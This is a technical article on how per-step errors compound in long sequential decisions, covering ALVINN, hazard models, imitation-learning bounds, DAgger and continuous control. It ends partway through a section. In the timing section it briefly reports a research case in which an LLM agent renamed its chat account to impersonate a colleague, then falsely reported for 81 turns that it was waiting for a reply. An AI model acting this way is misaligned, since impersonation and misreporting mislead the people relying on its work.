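# How small per-step errors compound in long sequential decisions by learned policies

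## What it means for errors to compound

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A learned policy is trained on recorded examples or a reward signal rather than written out by a programmer. Steering a car, playing chess and repairing software with a language model all take many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation the policy faces next. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph in a hundred will mislabel about a hundred in ten thousand, because no photograph affects the one after it. A policy with the same error rate can do far less or far more total damage, depending on how a wrong action affects later steps.

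### ALVINN and the missing examples

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a van by turning an image of the road into a direction of travel. The version described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver's steering, but he foresaw that the network would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake. He soon switched to human steering, and in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* he pointed out that the training data contain no recoveries because a person steers down the middle of the road. When the network drives for itself, it will stray now and then, and it must then act on views for which no one has shown it how to steer.

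Pomerleau used software to generate the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more views, as if the van were off-centre or pointing at an angle, and adjusted the driver's steering to match. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a simpler variant with seven shifts to each side, a quarter of a metre apart. About five minutes of human driving was then enough to train the network. It processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, for up to half a mile at a time.

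This van illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *state* is the situation the policy faces at a given step, including the effects of its earlier actions; here it is the view from the van's current position. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one run. Half a mile at 20 miles per hour takes 90 seconds, so at 25 steering decisions per second, H is 2,250. *Behaviour cloning* is training by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions, and *distribution shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches by its own actions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same drift into unfamiliar states in current robot policies.

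The *per-step error rate*, ε, is the probability that the policy picks a wrong action at one step. It means little unless we specify which states it is averaged over. A cloned driving policy might err on 1% of views from the centre of the lane and on half of the views from the verge. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) averages over the expert's states. It defines ε as the probability that the cloned policy would have chosen a different action from the expert, averaged over the H steps of an expert's run.

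Error rates matter because errors can reduce reward. *Value loss* is how much less total reward a policy earns over a run than the expert or optimal play would. If the van earns one point for every step on the road and leaves it for good after 2,000 of 2,250 steps, the value loss is 250. *Recoverability* describes how little reward is lost to a single error if every later action is correct. Foster and colleagues measure it as the largest drop in expected reward, over all states and steps, from taking one wrong action and then following the expert. A small number means that a policy can recover from its mistakes. Errors *compound* when value loss grows faster than linearly with the number of steps because one error makes later ones more likely or more harmful.

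What counts as a wrong action depends on the setting. In behaviour cloning, it is any departure from the expert, even a harmless one. In a solved game, wrong moves can be identified with an *oracle*, a solver or table that gives the correct move in every position. Errors are harder to identify in games of cooperation. A player may *defect*, choosing the self-serving action over the cooperative one, either on purpose or through a *tremble*, a random slip that produces an unintended move, and the record of moves can look the same in both cases.

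### The simplest model

Suppose a policy picks the right action with probability p at every step, independently of the other steps, and any wrong action makes the run fail. A run of H steps then succeeds with probability p^H, which equals one half when H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Chance of a right action (p) | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | about 69 steps | 1 step |
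| 0.999 | 90% | about 693 steps | about 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | about 6,931 steps | about 100 steps |

When the per-step error rate ε is small, the run length with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/ε steps, so cutting errors tenfold makes that length ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which takes its simplifying assumptions from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, emphasizes this benefit. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a single-step test score, which looks like stagnation, but it extends the feasible run from 69 steps to 693. However, as the last column shows, the run length at 99% reliability is only about one seventieth of the length at 50%.

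The model fits ALVINN poorly. On new simulated images, the 1989 network chose a turn within two output units of the correct one, out of 45 units, about 90% of the time. If every larger error had ended the drive, the network would have had about an even chance of being off the road by the seventh image. But it drove several miles of simulated road without straying, probably because a slightly wrong turn moves the van only a little, and the network can correct for that on the next image.

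The model assumes a constant error rate, independence between steps, and no recovery. All three are open to test.

To let the error rate vary between steps, we can replace ε with a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance of surviving N steps as the product (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N), where λ_t is the hazard at step t. If the hazard is constant, the product over H steps reduces to p^H. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observes that a constant hazard also gives the policy a half-life, because the median remaining life of a run is the same however long it has already survived. Ord measures in minutes of human work rather than steps because his data concern the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR of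 the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This time horizon is different from H.

Some evidence suggests that the per-step error rate is not constant. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total of numbers, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. It fell further when the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, in which a model becomes more likely to err because its own earlier errors are in its context. This means that errors at different steps are not independent either.

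Dependence between steps does not always make matters worse, though. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied agents, language models that act through software tools, and found that in software engineering a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those two rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Independent errors at 4.8% would leave about 9% of 50-step runs entirely clean. With the errors bunched together as they are, the figure is about 22%. Bunching spoils some runs thoroughly and spares others, so an average error rate fed into p^H can be too gloomy about the share of flawless runs. (Part of the bunching may reflect hard tasks, which produce many wrong steps whether or not one causes the next.)

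Recovery affects how errors compound more than anything else does. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 probability of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 0.05 probability of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. That rises to about 60% if a contaminated run also has a 0.25 probability per step of becoming clean again. These probabilities are invented, but Rahman and colleagues found that agents do recover, solving the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake.

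*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of dependent requests to software services, allows a direct comparison of the whole model with results. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average, so if segments were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains. It actually passed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which covers only the final result and the earlier checks that later work depends on, so an agent could fail an intermediate segment and still pass the chain. Even so, p^H is better used as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, likewise calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

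### Four ways loss can grow

How loss grows with H depends on what each step is worth as well as on how often the policy errs.

Expected loss can level off as the number of steps grows. A courier who earns one fixed fee per delivery cannot lose more than that fee, however long the route. Under the p^H model with p = 0.99, the expected loss is 63% of the fee over 100 steps and 87% over 200. With a single payment at the end, the expected loss never grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps. These errors therefore accumulate without compounding in the sense defined above, although people often call p^H "compounding error".

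Loss grows in proportion to H when every error adds the same amount of loss. A typist who hits a wrong key once in a hundred letters, and needs two extra keystrokes to fix each mistake, makes 20 extra keystrokes in 1,000 letters and 40 in 2,000.

Loss grows with the square of H only when the effects of errors last. If the van earns a point for every step on the road and its first error puts it in a ditch for the rest of the run, an error at step t loses H − t + 1 points. A longer run gives the van more chances to err and more points to lose after an error. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, almost four times as much for twice the distance. The loss can't keep growing this fast, because a run of H steps has only H points to lose. By 10,000 steps, the expected loss is about 9,000 and grows roughly in proportion to H. The H² factor also appears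 in the classic worst-case bound for behaviour cloning, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) states as up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this factor "error compounding".

Errors grow exponentially when each step multiplies the deviation left by the step before. If a driver overcorrects so that every swerve is 10% wider than the last, a deviation of one centimetre becomes 1.2 metres after 50 swerves and 138 metres after 100. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imperfect copy of an expert can cause exponential growth even in a physical system that is stable by itself.

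### Three questions about timing

Claims that policies "fail early" or "fail late" conflate three different things: when a policy is most likely to err, when an error does the most harm, and when the failure becomes visible.

The hazard rate is the chance that a run with no errors so far makes one at a given step, and a count of first errors is a poor guide to it. With a constant hazard of 3% over 100 steps, half of the runs that go wrong make their first error within the first 22 steps, because more runs are still error-free at the early steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found in 1,794 coding-agent runs that failures typically begin within the first few steps. That finding is useful for catching failures, but it does not by itself establish that agents are worse at early steps than at late ones.

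Mixing easy and hard tasks creates a similar illusion, which Ord raises as a possible flaw in his own analysis. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and half have 0.1%. The average hazard starts at 0.55%. After 300 steps, nearly all the hard runs have failed, and the average among the surviving runs is about 0.16%. The policy appears to become more reliable over time, even though the hazard within each run is constant.

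The damage an error does follows a different schedule, which depends on the task's reward. An error that puts the van in the ditch loses H points at the first step and one point at the last. For the courier with a single fee, a fatal error loses the same amount at any step. An agent that drafts a payment, checks it and then sends it can correct a wrong account number at any point before sending, so errors do the most damage at the end. A policy might therefore err mostly where errors do little damage, and its average error rate would then exaggerate the harm. It is just as possible that a policy errs mostly where errors do the most damage, and the average would then understate the harm.

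An error can become visible long after it occurs. In 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, Wang and colleagues found that the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run's length. A language model made these annotations, and the researchers report no human check on agreement, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Rahman and colleagues analysed steps labelled by human annotators. In 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the final step looked correct on its own.

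Wang and colleagues describe a run in which this happened. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking a question, so the failure lay in the steps before the wait, 81 turns before the run ended.

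## Proofs about policies that copy an expert

A cloned policy learns from the states an expert visits but must act in states it reaches itself. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how to learn a task from an expert's actions, have tried to work out how much reward the policy can lose because of this mismatch. Their main tool is an identity that splits the value lost over a whole run into losses from single actions.

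### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance difference lemma while looking for safe ways to improve a policy from reward. It holds for any pair of policies. For an expert and a learner over a run of H steps, it reads:

value loss = Σ E[ Qₜ(sₜ, expert's action) − Qₜ(sₜ, learner's action) ], summed over t = 1, …, H

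Here sₜ is the state the learner has reached at step t through its own earlier actions, and E averages over the learner's possible runs. Qₜ(s, a) is the expected reward from step t onwards for taking action a in state s and then letting the expert make every later decision. The difference in brackets is therefore the expected reward lost through one choice by the learner if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is zero where the learner and the expert agree, and negative where the learner's action is better than the expert's.

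The proof compares runs in which the learner makes the first few decisions and the expert makes the rest. Suppose H is 3, and write LLE for the expected reward of a run in which the learner makes the first two decisions and the expert makes the third. The value loss, EEE − LLL, equals (EEE − LEE) + (LEE − LLE) + (LLE − LLL). The two runs in each bracket differ only in who makes one decision. For example, LEE − LLE is the expected reward lost when the learner instead of the expert makes the second decision, in a state the learner itself reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell use this argument in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Kakade and Langford's own version covers endless runs in which later rewards count for less. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves that version line by line and leaves the H-step form as an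 exercise.

Suppose a van earns one point for every step on the road, and the learner steers it into a ditch at step 40 of 100. It loses 61 points, and under the lemma all 61 count against step 40. The learner's later actions add no loss, because the expert could not get the van out either. Now suppose the van only strays onto a grass verge, from which the expert would return within a few steps. Straying adds little loss in itself, but each later step on which the learner fails to steer back adds more. So when recovery is possible, the loss depends heavily on how well the learner drives on the verge, and the expert's recordings contain no examples of that.

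### The quadratic bound

The lemma uses the learner's errors in states the learner visits, but recordings of the expert only let us measure the learner's errors in states the expert visits. Because the lemma holds for any pair of policies, we can swap the learner and the expert. The states then come from the expert's runs, and Q is calculated as if the learner makes all the later decisions. We can now measure the error rate, but each error may lose more points, since the learner may never act sensibly again. If each step is worth at most one point, an error at step t can lose up to the H − t + 1 points still available.

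Suppose that at each step of the expert's run, the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε. The value loss is then at most ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or εH(H + 1)/2. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, that is 50.5 points, even though the learner disagrees with the expert only once per expert run on average. Earlier steps contribute more to this bound, with 1 point from step 1 and 0.01 from step 100.

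The bound doubles if ε is only an average over the steps. A learner that is always wrong at step 1 and always right afterwards also has an average error rate of 1% over 100 steps, and it could lose all 100 points. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the general bound, which limits the value loss to H²ε when ε is averaged over the expert's states.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a more intuitive derivation, in which the van's first error puts it in a ditch and ends the run. With the same ε and H, this gives about 37 points. This is lower than 50.5 because the van can go off the road only once per run, and a van that avoids an error now might still make one later.

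Without further assumptions about the task, the bound cannot grow more slowly than H². In a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite, a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and errs with probability ε when it sees the correct previous item. When it sees its own previous prediction instead, it makes an expected H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H + 1))/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, that is about 29 mistakes instead of one. The formula describes a process in which one slip makes every later item wrong until another slip happens to correct the sequence, so about half the items in a long enough run are wrong.

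### A policy with and without a way back

In a two-state chain, the time a policy spends off track depends heavily on whether it can recover. Suppose the policy starts on track, has a 1% chance of leaving the track at each step, and earns nothing while off track. If it can't return, it is off track at step t with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to an average of about 37 steps off track in a run of 100. If it instead has a 20% chance of returning at each step, the probability of being off track levels off near 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or 4.8%, and the average total over 100 steps is about 4.6.

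| Steps in the run (H) | Expected steps off track, no return | Expected steps off track, 20% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 901.0 | 47.4 |

The two policies leave the track at the same rate, but only one can return to it. Going from 100 to 200 steps triples the loss of the policy that cannot return and only doubles the loss of the other. At 1,000 steps, the policy that cannot return has lost 90% of the available reward, and the other has lost less than 5%.

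The chance of return also changes which errors do the most damage. If the policy cannot return to the track, it loses 100 points by leaving at step 1 of 100 and 50 points by leaving at step 51. If it can return, a spell off track lasts five steps on average, so it loses about 5 points in either case. The loss is still about 4.5 points with ten steps to go, and it drops to 1 only at the last step. Early errors are therefore especially damaging only when the policy cannot recover, or recovers slowly compared with the length of the run.

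### DAgger

The 20% chance of return can come from training examples that show recovery. Pomerleau gave ALVINN artificial examples of returning to the road centre. Another way to get such examples is to put the learner in control and ask the expert what to do.

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already contained a method of this kind, called forward training. It trains one policy for step 1, runs it, trains another policy for step 2 on the states that result, and so on. Each policy then trains on the same kinds of states it will meet in use. But a run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, needs only one policy at a time. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell set it out as a loop:

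1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. Let the learned policy perform the task. For every state it reaches, ask the expert which action would have been right there.
3. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

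In an optional variant, the expert takes a randomly chosen share of the actions in step 2, and this share shrinks each round. This keeps the early, error-prone policies from filling the dataset with situations that later policies will never reach.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on recoverability. Here μ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose, in any state the learner might reach, if the expert then takes over. For the van beside a ditch, μ can be as large as H. In the two-state chain it is about 5, the average time off track. If reward counts agreements with the expert, μ is at most 1, because a wrong action loses only its own point. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note that μ stays small when the expert, starting from the learner's mistake, soon returns to states it would have visited anyway.

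Because μ is a maximum, it can be pessimistic. A single state where a mistake would be disastrous makes μ large if the learner could reach it, even if almost every other mistake is harmless.

Each bracketed term in the lemma's sum is at most μ when the learner and the expert disagree, and zero when they agree. The value loss is therefore at most μHε, where ε is now averaged over the learner's own states. In the two-state chain, this bound is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5 points, close to the true loss of 4.6.

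The remaining step is to find a policy with a low error rate in the states it visits itself, which is hard because retraining the policy changes those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell treat the rounds of DAgger as a problem in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of choices and learns the loss from each one afterwards. A no-regret method is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method for certain well-behaved loss functions. The learned policies, each judged on the states it visited itself, therefore have an average error close to that of the best single policy on all those states. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so it has a low error rate in its own states.

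The resulting guarantee limits the value loss to μHε plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH. This bound is linear in H if μ does not grow with H. If μ is proportional to H, the bound is quadratic again, because the expert's advice on recovering from a mistake doesn't help when even the expert cannot recover.

This guarantee also defines ε differently from the quadratic bound. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy across all the states that the learned policies visited, including the verges and near-crashes, so it may be much higher than the error rate on the expert's runs. With H = 100, μ = 5 and a 1% error rate on the expert's states, Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound is 100 points and DAgger's is about 500ε. DAgger therefore has the better guarantee as long as its ε is below about 20%, which is 20 times the error rate on the expert's states.

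Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. Five times a second, the learner applied a linear formula to a 25-by-19-pixel image to choose a steering value. Each training round was one lap, about 1,000 decisions. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, which is far fewer rounds than the guarantee requires.

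In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions. The learner saw only features of the recent screen images, plus a few facts about Mario and the last six actions, and decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After up to 20 rounds of 5,000 decisions each, DAgger travelled 2,980 units per stage on average, or 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Behaviour cloning levelled off at a much lower score, partly because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to it. One jump would have freed Mario, so μ is small in this kind of task, but cloning still does badly because the learner stays stuck for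 most of the run.

A third test, on handwriting, gave a much smaller gain. The program read words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. Training it with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Ignoring the previous letter gave 82%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same, so DAgger had less error to prevent.

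DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert alike, although the lemma weights each one by how much it worsens the outcome. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, developed an interactive method that uses information about how much actions worsen the outcome. A learner can then prioritize avoiding the ditch over matching the expert's exact line through a bend.

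### What no method can beat in the worst case

Ross and Bagnell showed that a policy with error rate ε can lose on the order of H²ε. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang, Jiao and Ramchandran pointed out that this result does not establish how much a sensible learner must lose. In the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight, behaviour cloning would not produce the policy with error rate ε, and it loses nothing after seeing a single expert run.

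So the four researchers asked how much value any method must lose when it learns from N expert runs. They studied tasks with S possible states, in which the right action in a state can differ from one step to the next. Behaviour cloning copies the expert in any state where it has seen the expert act at that step, and guesses in the others. If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same state at the same step, cloning errs only in states it has not seen at that step. The chance that a new expert run is in such a state at a given step is at most about S/N. Substituting this for ε in the quadratic bound gives a value loss of about SH²/N, up to a constant factor. They also proved a slightly weaker bound, with an extra factor of log N, for experts that choose at random.

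Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no method can improve on SH²/N across all such tasks, even if the learner can act in the task for N episodes and is given the expert's action in every state it visits, as in DAgger. A learner that reaches a state for the first time has no data on what the expert would do there or where its own actions lead. They constructed tasks in which a wrong action in such a state has lasting consequences.

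This result is compatible with the guarantee for DAgger, which contains a factor μ that can be as large as H. If mistakes are recoverable, asking the expert does help. According to Foster and colleagues, Rajaraman and co-authors showed in 2020 and 2021 that interaction reduces the H² in this setting to μH.

It also helps to know the task's dynamics, meaning where each action leads from each state, as a robotics team with an accurate simulator roughly does. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this setting, Mimic-MD, splits the expert's runs into two halves. It copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate where the expert tends to go after leaving those states, then chooses its remaining actions so that its own runs, computed from the known dynamics, visit the same states as often as the expert does. A learner that has strayed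 can therefore work out how to return to where the expert would be, without having seen the expert do it.

For a deterministic expert, the value loss of Mimic-MD is at most about the smaller of SH^1.5/N and H√(S/N). With 10 states, 100 steps and 10,000 expert runs, and ignoring constant factors, behaviour cloning could lose 10 points and Mimic-MD 1 point. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a loss below SH/N, or 0.1 points in this example, even with known dynamics. They did not determine where between 0.1 and 1 the true limit lies. Mimic-MD is also hard to compute in general, but they showed that an approximate solution adds only its approximation error to the bound.

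### Cloning without dependence on H

In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that ordinary behaviour cloning can have a value loss that does not depend on H, if it minimises the logarithmic loss. For more than a decade, the earlier results had suggested that long tasks require an expert who can answer questions. The logarithmic loss is the sum, over all recorded steps, of log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actual action. Language models train on the same quantity when they learn to predict the next word.

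The result comes with conditions. The set of policies that the learner can choose from must include the expert's own policy, an assumption called realizability. The expert must be deterministic. The total reward for a run must lie between 0 and some number R. If the learner chooses among a finite number of policies, M, and trains on n expert runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its value loss is at most

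8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 expert runs guarantee a value loss below 0.1. The same number is enough whether each run has 50 steps or 5,000, provided that R and M stay the same.

The loss can still depend on H through either of those two quantities. If every step is worth up to one point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H. With S states, A actions and one policy for the whole run, there are A^S candidate policies, so ln M is S ln A. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, ln M is H times as large. Foster and colleagues call using one policy for the whole run parameter sharing. It means, for example, that a driver who has learned to brake at a red light does not need to learn it again for each later step. They note that nearly all practical imitation learning uses parameter sharing.

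| For a fixed number of expert runs | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward capped at a fixed amount | no growth with H | grows with H |
| Up to one point per step | grows with H | grows with H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the setting in the bottom right cell, so their H² limit agrees with the newer result. In a 2021 paper, Rajaraman and others had already found linear growth with shared parameters, but only for deterministic policies of a linear form and with a less practical training method.

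The new result must also be consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which does not involve parameter sharing, and the proof shows how it can be. Foster and colleagues count wrong runs, those in which the learner disagrees with the expert at least once, instead of wrong steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and a deterministic expert take the same actions and so face the same states. The probability that the learner departs from the expert somewhere on its own run therefore equals the probability, ρ, that it would disagree somewhere on an expert's run. This means the calculation does not need to account for distribution shift. Since a run can lose at most R, the value loss is at most Rρ. With logarithmic loss, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however many steps a run has.

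Suppose that each run has 100 steps and 100 points at stake, that one expert run in a hundred takes place in fog, and that the learner drives perfectly in clear weather. It can then lose at most 1 point per run on average. If it makes a single wrong turn in each foggy run, its error rate over all steps is 0.01%, and Ross and Bagnell's bound H²ε is 1 point. If it is wrong at every step in the fog, its error rate is 1% and the bound is 100 points, although it can still lose only 1 on average. The bound holds in both cases, but it is far too pessimistic when many errors fall in the same few runs. Someone who knows only that ε is 1% cannot rule out that the errors are spread over every run, which could produce losses of the size Ross and Bagnell described. Foster and colleagues also know how the learner was trained and that a perfect copy of the expert was available to it.

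Foster and colleagues also proved a matching limit. With one point per step, every method must lose at least an amount proportional to H/n on some tasks with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, even when μ = 1 and the method can query the expert. So when parameters are shared and a perfect copy is available, interactive methods such as DAgger have no general advantage in how their loss grows with H.

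Counting disagreements gives the same guarantee as logarithmic loss if all the candidate policies are deterministic and training ends with no disagreements on the recorded runs. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, the leftover error is multiplied by both R and H under the disagreement count, but only by R under logarithmic loss.

Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy because a learner needs many examples to distinguish their habits from chance. The loss then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. Foster and colleagues proved that, when each step is worth one point, the number of expert runs needed for a given value loss can grow with H², even if the policy shares parameters across steps and the learner can ask the expert questions. The number grows linearly with H if no single action can raise or lower the expected total by more than a fixed amount. This condition resembles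 recoverability but is stricter, since it also limits how much an action can improve on the expert's.

### Tests with longer runs

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues lengthened the run while keeping the total reward at stake roughly constant. They trained an expert network or took an existing one, recorded its runs, and trained a fresh network of the same design to copy it, so a perfect match was possible in principle. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure earns reward for walking to the right without falling, and Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. H ranged from 50 to 500 in both.

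The older bound would allow the loss to grow tenfold over that range, but the loss stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. The researchers suggest that longer runs help because they contain more examples, since n runs of H steps provide nH recorded actions. These results fit the theory well, but a worst-case bound does not predict that the loss will grow quickly in any particular task. The results show that compounding is avoidable in these two tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

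The results were less tidy on two other tasks. In one, a car moved forward through a grid of lanes and had to dodge obstacles to reach a goal, and any collision meant failure. In the other, a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, using exactly H further symbols, and earned a point only if the whole string was valid. The loss rose slightly with H for the car and clearly for the brackets.

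Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder to represent as H grows, which their theory allows for. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights increased with H, a lot for the brackets and only a little for the car. The explanation is plausible, but the measure is indirect. A practitioner who lengthens a task will often make it more complicated too, and may then see losses grow even though the theorem is correct.

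The square-error loss that Pomerleau used performed about as well as logarithmic loss on Walker2d and the car task. This suggests that shared parameters and an expert the policy can copy explain the flat curves more than the exact loss function does.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Realizability is the condition that real tasks are most likely to violate. In Super Tux Kart, the learner steered with a linear function of a tiny image, which could hardly reproduce everything a person does. In Mario, the learner copied a planner that had information the learner lacked. Both of the main DAgger experiments therefore fail to meet the conditions of the H-free guarantee. This helps explain why more expert data did not improve cloning in those games, while a large amount might have been enough in Walker2d.

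Foster and colleagues briefly discuss the case where even the best available policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states. Cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements can then lose an amount proportional to RHε, however much data it has. With one point per step, this is H²ε again. They also prove a bound for logarithmic loss that has no explicit dependence on H, but it uses a stricter measure of mismatch that compares whole runs. A learner with an unavoidable 1% chance of error at every step departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs, so for such a learner most of the dependence on H has moved into the measure of mismatch.

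Interaction with the environment seems most valuable when the learner cannot match the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and therefore needs to interact with the environment. For example, a robot that cannot grip a cup the way its teacher does gains little from more recordings of the teacher's grip. It would do better to try its own imperfect grips and find out which ones it can recover from.

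Foster and colleagues also give examples in which interaction helps even though a perfect copy is available. In one, the task has only two steps. The expert's behaviour at step 1 is random and very complicated, but any mistake there is easy to correct at step 2. A learner that has only recordings must master step 1, and it needs more runs the more complicated that step is. DAgger can ignore step 1, learn the correction, and match the expert's reward after a small, fixed number of episodes. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it involves correcting mistakes, as the van needed to do on the verge, and the benefit does not depend on the length of the run.

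These proofs mostly treat an action as either right or wrong. That works for discrete actions, such as typing a bracket or pressing a button. But a copied steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, and in continuous tasks like steering, small deviations can grow exponentially with the number of steps H.

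## Proofs and simulations for continuous control

If an expert steers a van by 3.20 degrees and a cloned policy steers it by 3.21, scoring each action as right or wrong counts this as an error, although the van's path barely changes. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie show how badly this affects the earlier theory. A learner that sees n exact samples of a gently varying function can get within about 1/n of it on average, but its prediction for a new input will still almost always be slightly wrong. The per-step error rate ε is then 1 regardless of how much data the learner has, so the quadratic bound H²ε is useless. The H-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues also relies on exact matches, so it does not carry over to this setting. Rounding angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible, but it would add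 a small error at every step.

With continuous actions we therefore need to track the size of errors. We can do this by measuring the *deviation*, the distance between the learner's state and the state the expert would have reached. The loss over a long run depends on whether the deviation tends to shrink or grow from one step to the next.

### A deviation that shrinks or grows

Suppose that each step multiplies the existing deviation x by a number a and adds a new error e:

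xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + e

Starting from zero, the deviation after H steps is e(1 + a + a² + … + a^(H − 1)).

| Multiplier (a) | 1 cm deviation after 50 steps, no new errors | 1 mm of new error per step, after 50 steps | The same, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.17 m | 1.16 m | 138 m |

With a = 0.9, the deviation levels off at e/(1 − a), or 10 mm. With a = 1.1, it grows exponentially until something stops it, such as the edge of the road.

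The multiplier also determines which errors contribute most to the deviation. With a = 1.1, the first ten errors account for 62% of the deviation at step 50. With a = 0.9, the last ten account for 65%, because the effects of earlier errors have mostly decayed by then.

Both the vehicle and the policy affect a. Suppose a van's sideways offset would persist if nobody steered, and a driver removes 10% of it at each step. Then a is 0.9. A clone that steers by the same amount in the wrong direction has a = 1.1. If the driver always stayed exactly on the centre line, the recordings would only show that a centred van needs no correction, so both policies would fit them perfectly.

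### Exponential loss in a stable system

This van needs its driver to bring it back to the centre. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a poor copy can produce exponential loss even in a system that settles down by itself.

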